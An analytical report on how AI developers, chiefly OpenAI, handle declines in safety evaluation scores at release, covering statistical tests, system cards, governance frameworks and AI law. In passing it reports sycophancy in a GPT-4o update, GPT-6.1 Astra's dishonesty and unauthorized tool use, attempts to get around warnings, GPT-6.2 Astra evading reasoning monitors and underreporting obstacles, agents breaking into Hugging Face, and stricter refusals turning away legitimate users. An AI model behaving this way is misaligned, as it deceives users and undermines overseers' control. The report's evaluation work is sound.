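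In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on automated AI tests. Its voluntary practices include analysing and reporting results, and ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Another NIST publication tested statistical models related to the hierarchical analysis described earlier, using results from 22 language models. It found that these statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

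The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union also belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends considering statistical power when choosing the number of test items. It does not cover how to interpret results or how to test whether models refuse harmful requests, so it offers little help in interpreting the word "comparable" in a system card.

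Singh proposes a more specific standard, under which developers would state a margin, run a paired test, report how many individual results changed, compare their sample size with the number needed, and publish the result for each item. Singh checked 16 claims that compressed models were equivalent to the originals and found that none came with a margin stated in advance. The claims were about general ability rather than safety, but the same standard would work for safety categories.

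Publishing hard safety prompts could help attackers or let developers train models on the test. OpenAI could instead number the prompts and publish only each model's "safe" or "unsafe" label for each number. Readers could then repeat the McNemar test and run a non-inferiority test with any margin they chose.

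## What happens to a release when a category has declined?

OpenAI usually releases a model even when some of its safety scores have declined. In different cases it has promised later improvements, relied on protections outside the model, or, before launch, changed what the model refuses. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026 because of how the model behaved while carrying out tasks.

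### GPT-5.1: release first, improve later

OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 models in November 2025 despite declines in several categories, including hate and emotional reliance. It said it was working on improvements and would keep measuring how often bad answers occurred in real use. If the results were bad, it could add protections such as passing some conversations to "specific safer models".

Early results from live users gave OpenAI some reason not to delay the release. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on the hard prompts about emotional reliance but better in the live trial, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. The case for GPT-5.1 Instant was weaker because it did worse on emotional reliance in both tests, although the live result was uncertain.

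OpenAI later improved its scores in some of these categories. When it retested the older models for the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.808 for hate, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, released four months later, scored 0.943. Both scored 0.933 for sexual content. GPT-5.2 Instant improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, in simulated conversations about mental health (from 0.818 to 1.000) and emotional reliance (from 0.976 to 0.992).

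GPT-5.2 Instant scored below GPT-5.1 Instant on a test that inserts known jailbreaks into disallowed requests. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. It also noted that the model still did better than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant. That comparison is relevant to anyone who had used the October version, but it doesn't reduce the decline from GPT-5.1 Instant.

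### GPT-5.5 Instant: safeguards outside the model

GPT-5.5 Instant had significant declines in the sexual content and gore safety categories, and OpenAI relied on system-level safeguards to address them. One is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. Another restricts sexual content and gore for users OpenAI believes are under 18, so it depends on estimating their age correctly.

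In the card, OpenAI mentions no extra protection against gore for adults, although gore had the larger decline. It may consider gory descriptions a minor harm to adults, since the category doesn't include help with violence, but it doesn't give this reason.

The safeguard for sexual content could plausibly offset the decline. On the test prompts, the failure rate rose from 14.3% to 19.4%, so stopping about 26% of the new model's unsafe answers would bring the rate back to its old level. For gore, the share would be 55% (own calculation). OpenAI doesn't report what share of unsafe answers its safeguards stop. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.3 Instant had no such safeguard. If both models had the same one, users could still see more disallowed content than before.

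OpenAI says it tests models without safeguards such as filters to make sure their underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar". If that bar applies to the model alone, a filter can't make up for a low score. If OpenAI judges the model and the filter together, readers need a second score with the filter on.

OpenAI also promised to monitor the categories after launch and adjust its safeguards. It updated the model later in May. In the August 2026 card, the updated version scored more than 15 points higher than the original on both gore and sexual content. OpenAI doesn't say that the declines prompted this update. But it made large improvements within weeks, so a short delay might have spared users the weaker version.

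### GPT-6.2: changing what the models refuse

OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol before their release in November 2026, after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. According to the summary of OpenAI's card, which thezvi quotes, the company adjusted the models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests", meaning which of these requests they answer and which they refuse.

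OpenAI described a similar adjustment in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. For example, a question about a software flaw could come from an engineer who wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it.

A stricter boundary doesn't necessarily make a model harder to jailbreak. An attacker gets fewer useful answers just by asking, but a prompt that defeats the model's refusals may still work. The model will also refuse more people who have good reasons to ask. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and against new automated attacks. Results from such tests on GPT-6.2 before and after the adjustment would show how much of the lost resistance the adjustment recovered. thezvi describes the decline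 as only "partly mitigated".

At launch, OpenAI also planned to limit the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small, separately approved group.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite other declines. In some tests, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misconduct, but thezvi saw no sign of a plan to fix this problem.

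A delay would have had disadvantages for customers too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on professional and scientific work, at prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's for input and output text.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's safety categories didn't measure sycophancy. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

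OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

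The way OpenAI trained the update probably made the user results less reliable. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a sound one. If a live trial mainly measures whether users like a model, sycophancy may even improve the result.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances.

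This promise also matters for small declines, because testers' judgement can help when a score is inconclusive. If people who read the answers think a model has become worse at handling self-harm, a p-value of 0.25 is no reason to overrule them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and unauthorized actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the model could continue with tasks or use outside tools without permission. Astra was also better than earlier models at completing complex tasks, which could make its unauthorized actions more harmful.

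An agent exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work is a different kind of failure from a small, uncertain drop in a category score. An agent that exceeds its instructions can change files or contact other systems before anyone notices, whereas offensive text does harm when someone reads it. Honest reports matter because users rely on them to find out what the agent has done.

OpenAI went ahead with a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In a stress test of how safely a model operates a computer, its failure rate was 4.3%, down from 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. Digital Trends reports lower rates for Astra on both tests, 2.4% and 17.4%, which probably refer to GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale.

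GPT-6.1 Sol was a clear improvement on its predecessor but still worse than the larger model. A rule that blocks a model only when it has declined would allow the release however high the failure rate, whereas a maximum failure rate might still block it.

OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models seven weeks after reports that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models were also less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra about obstacles in their work, though their decline may have been much milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's. Without a published limit, readers can't tell how much dishonesty OpenAI would accept in a new model.

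### Who decides, and by what rule?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a formal process for handling capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A lower score for hate or gore doesn't by itself trigger the framework's requirements.

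*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Safeguards outside the model can require a lot of computing power. New monitoring was adding about 20% to the amount OpenAI needed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes its current process, which divides a model's development into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

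Reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. Leadership may take the decision to the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee may oversee it. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These standards leave room for judgement, and readers can't use them to predict whether a five-point fall in the self-harm score would delay a release.

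In 2025, OpenAI launched a public page of safety results. The company says it uses such results as "one part of our decision-making", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

Google comes closer to a fixed rule for child safety. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind says the model met the "required launch thresholds" for that category, which expert teams had developed. It mentions the thresholds when describing manual tests by specialists outside the model's development team. For other content policies, it reports only that safety was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's.

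Google doesn't publish the thresholds, and none of the OpenAI and Google cards discussed here gives a numerical limit for a content category. xAI came closest in its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, under which a model is acceptable if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. That limit applies to dangerous assistance, not to content such as hate or gore.

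A launch threshold and a non-inferiority margin would catch different problems. If a company requires a safe-response rate of at least 0.90, a model that falls from 0.97 to 0.91 still passes, although its failure rate has tripled from 3% to 9%. A three-point non-inferiority margin would block that model, but it could allow a series of small declines that eventually takes the score below 0.90. A company that used both rules could catch both sudden and gradual declines.

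### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. A company that has signed it must send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing such a model. The report must explain which systemic risks the company assessed and why it considers them acceptable.

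OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), sets out how the company intends to meet the EU code and California's law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Under the code, companies should also look for other systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. An extreme problem in an everyday category could conceivably qualify, but an ordinary fall in the hate or gore score would not.

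Under the code, companies should run rigorous evaluations and use safety margins that allow for uncertainty. The code also relaxes some duties for a new model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. These provisions concern systemic risks, and they don't oblige a company to publish its hate score, disclose that the score has fallen, or include a confidence interval.

The timetable is also too slow to catch most changes in everyday categories. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reviewing the EU reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. By comparison, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice within two months of its release.

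California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

The California law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to Blockport, the threshold in OpenAI's framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident; the California law also counts serious injuries. Thousands of separate harmful answers about self-harm would probably not count as one incident, even if their combined effect were severe.

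SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That doesn't cover the word "comparable" in a table of hate scores, although broader laws against deceiving consumers might.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows the California law and also addresses catastrophic harm. Neither law requires companies to report declines in everyday content categories or the uncertainty in those scores. OpenAI and Google publish such results voluntarily, so they can change the format or stop publishing them.

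### Should companies disclose more?

Outsiders could repeat a company's significance test if they had a list of the safe and unsafe labels, but they would need to see the model's answers to judge whether the labels were reasonable. The company could give independent specialists private access to those answers.

Companies have already allowed some outside checking. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A competitor has little reason to play down another company's decline. But the models were already public, so the tests could not affect their release.

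Fuller disclosure would also make models easier to compare over time. System cards describe a model at launch, and OpenAI intended its public results page to supplement them with continuing updates. If such a page listed results for every version of a model on the same test, readers could see whether a later update had reversed a decline.

The strongest objection is that test prompts could leak to attackers or into training data. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI calls one set of questions about biological threats "uncontaminated" because it created them with a partner and never published them.

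But the same card gives the size of another unpublished test, 350 virology questions, without revealing its contents. The risk of a leak therefore doesn't justify leaving out the number of hate or self-harm prompts.

Another concern, and a reasonable one, is that readers will mistake chance variation for real harm. A journalist who saw six lower scores in a table might report that a model had become less safe in six ways. But OpenAI already publishes the scores, and confidence intervals would make that mistake less likely. OpenAI has also published a result it considered unreliable. The GPT-5.5 Instant card includes a decline in jailbreak resistance "for purposes of transparency", with a warning that the comparison may change as the test improves.

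Companies may also fear losing customers if they report declines openly. A company that names ten declines can look less safe than a competitor that names none, even if the competitor's model is worse or its tests are easier. Openness can also earn praise, as when thezvi praised OpenAI's plain statement about GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance, but praise from a specialist blogger may not make up for a bad headline. If every large developer had to report the number of prompts, the change and its confidence interval for each category, a company would gain much less by keeping quiet about its declines.
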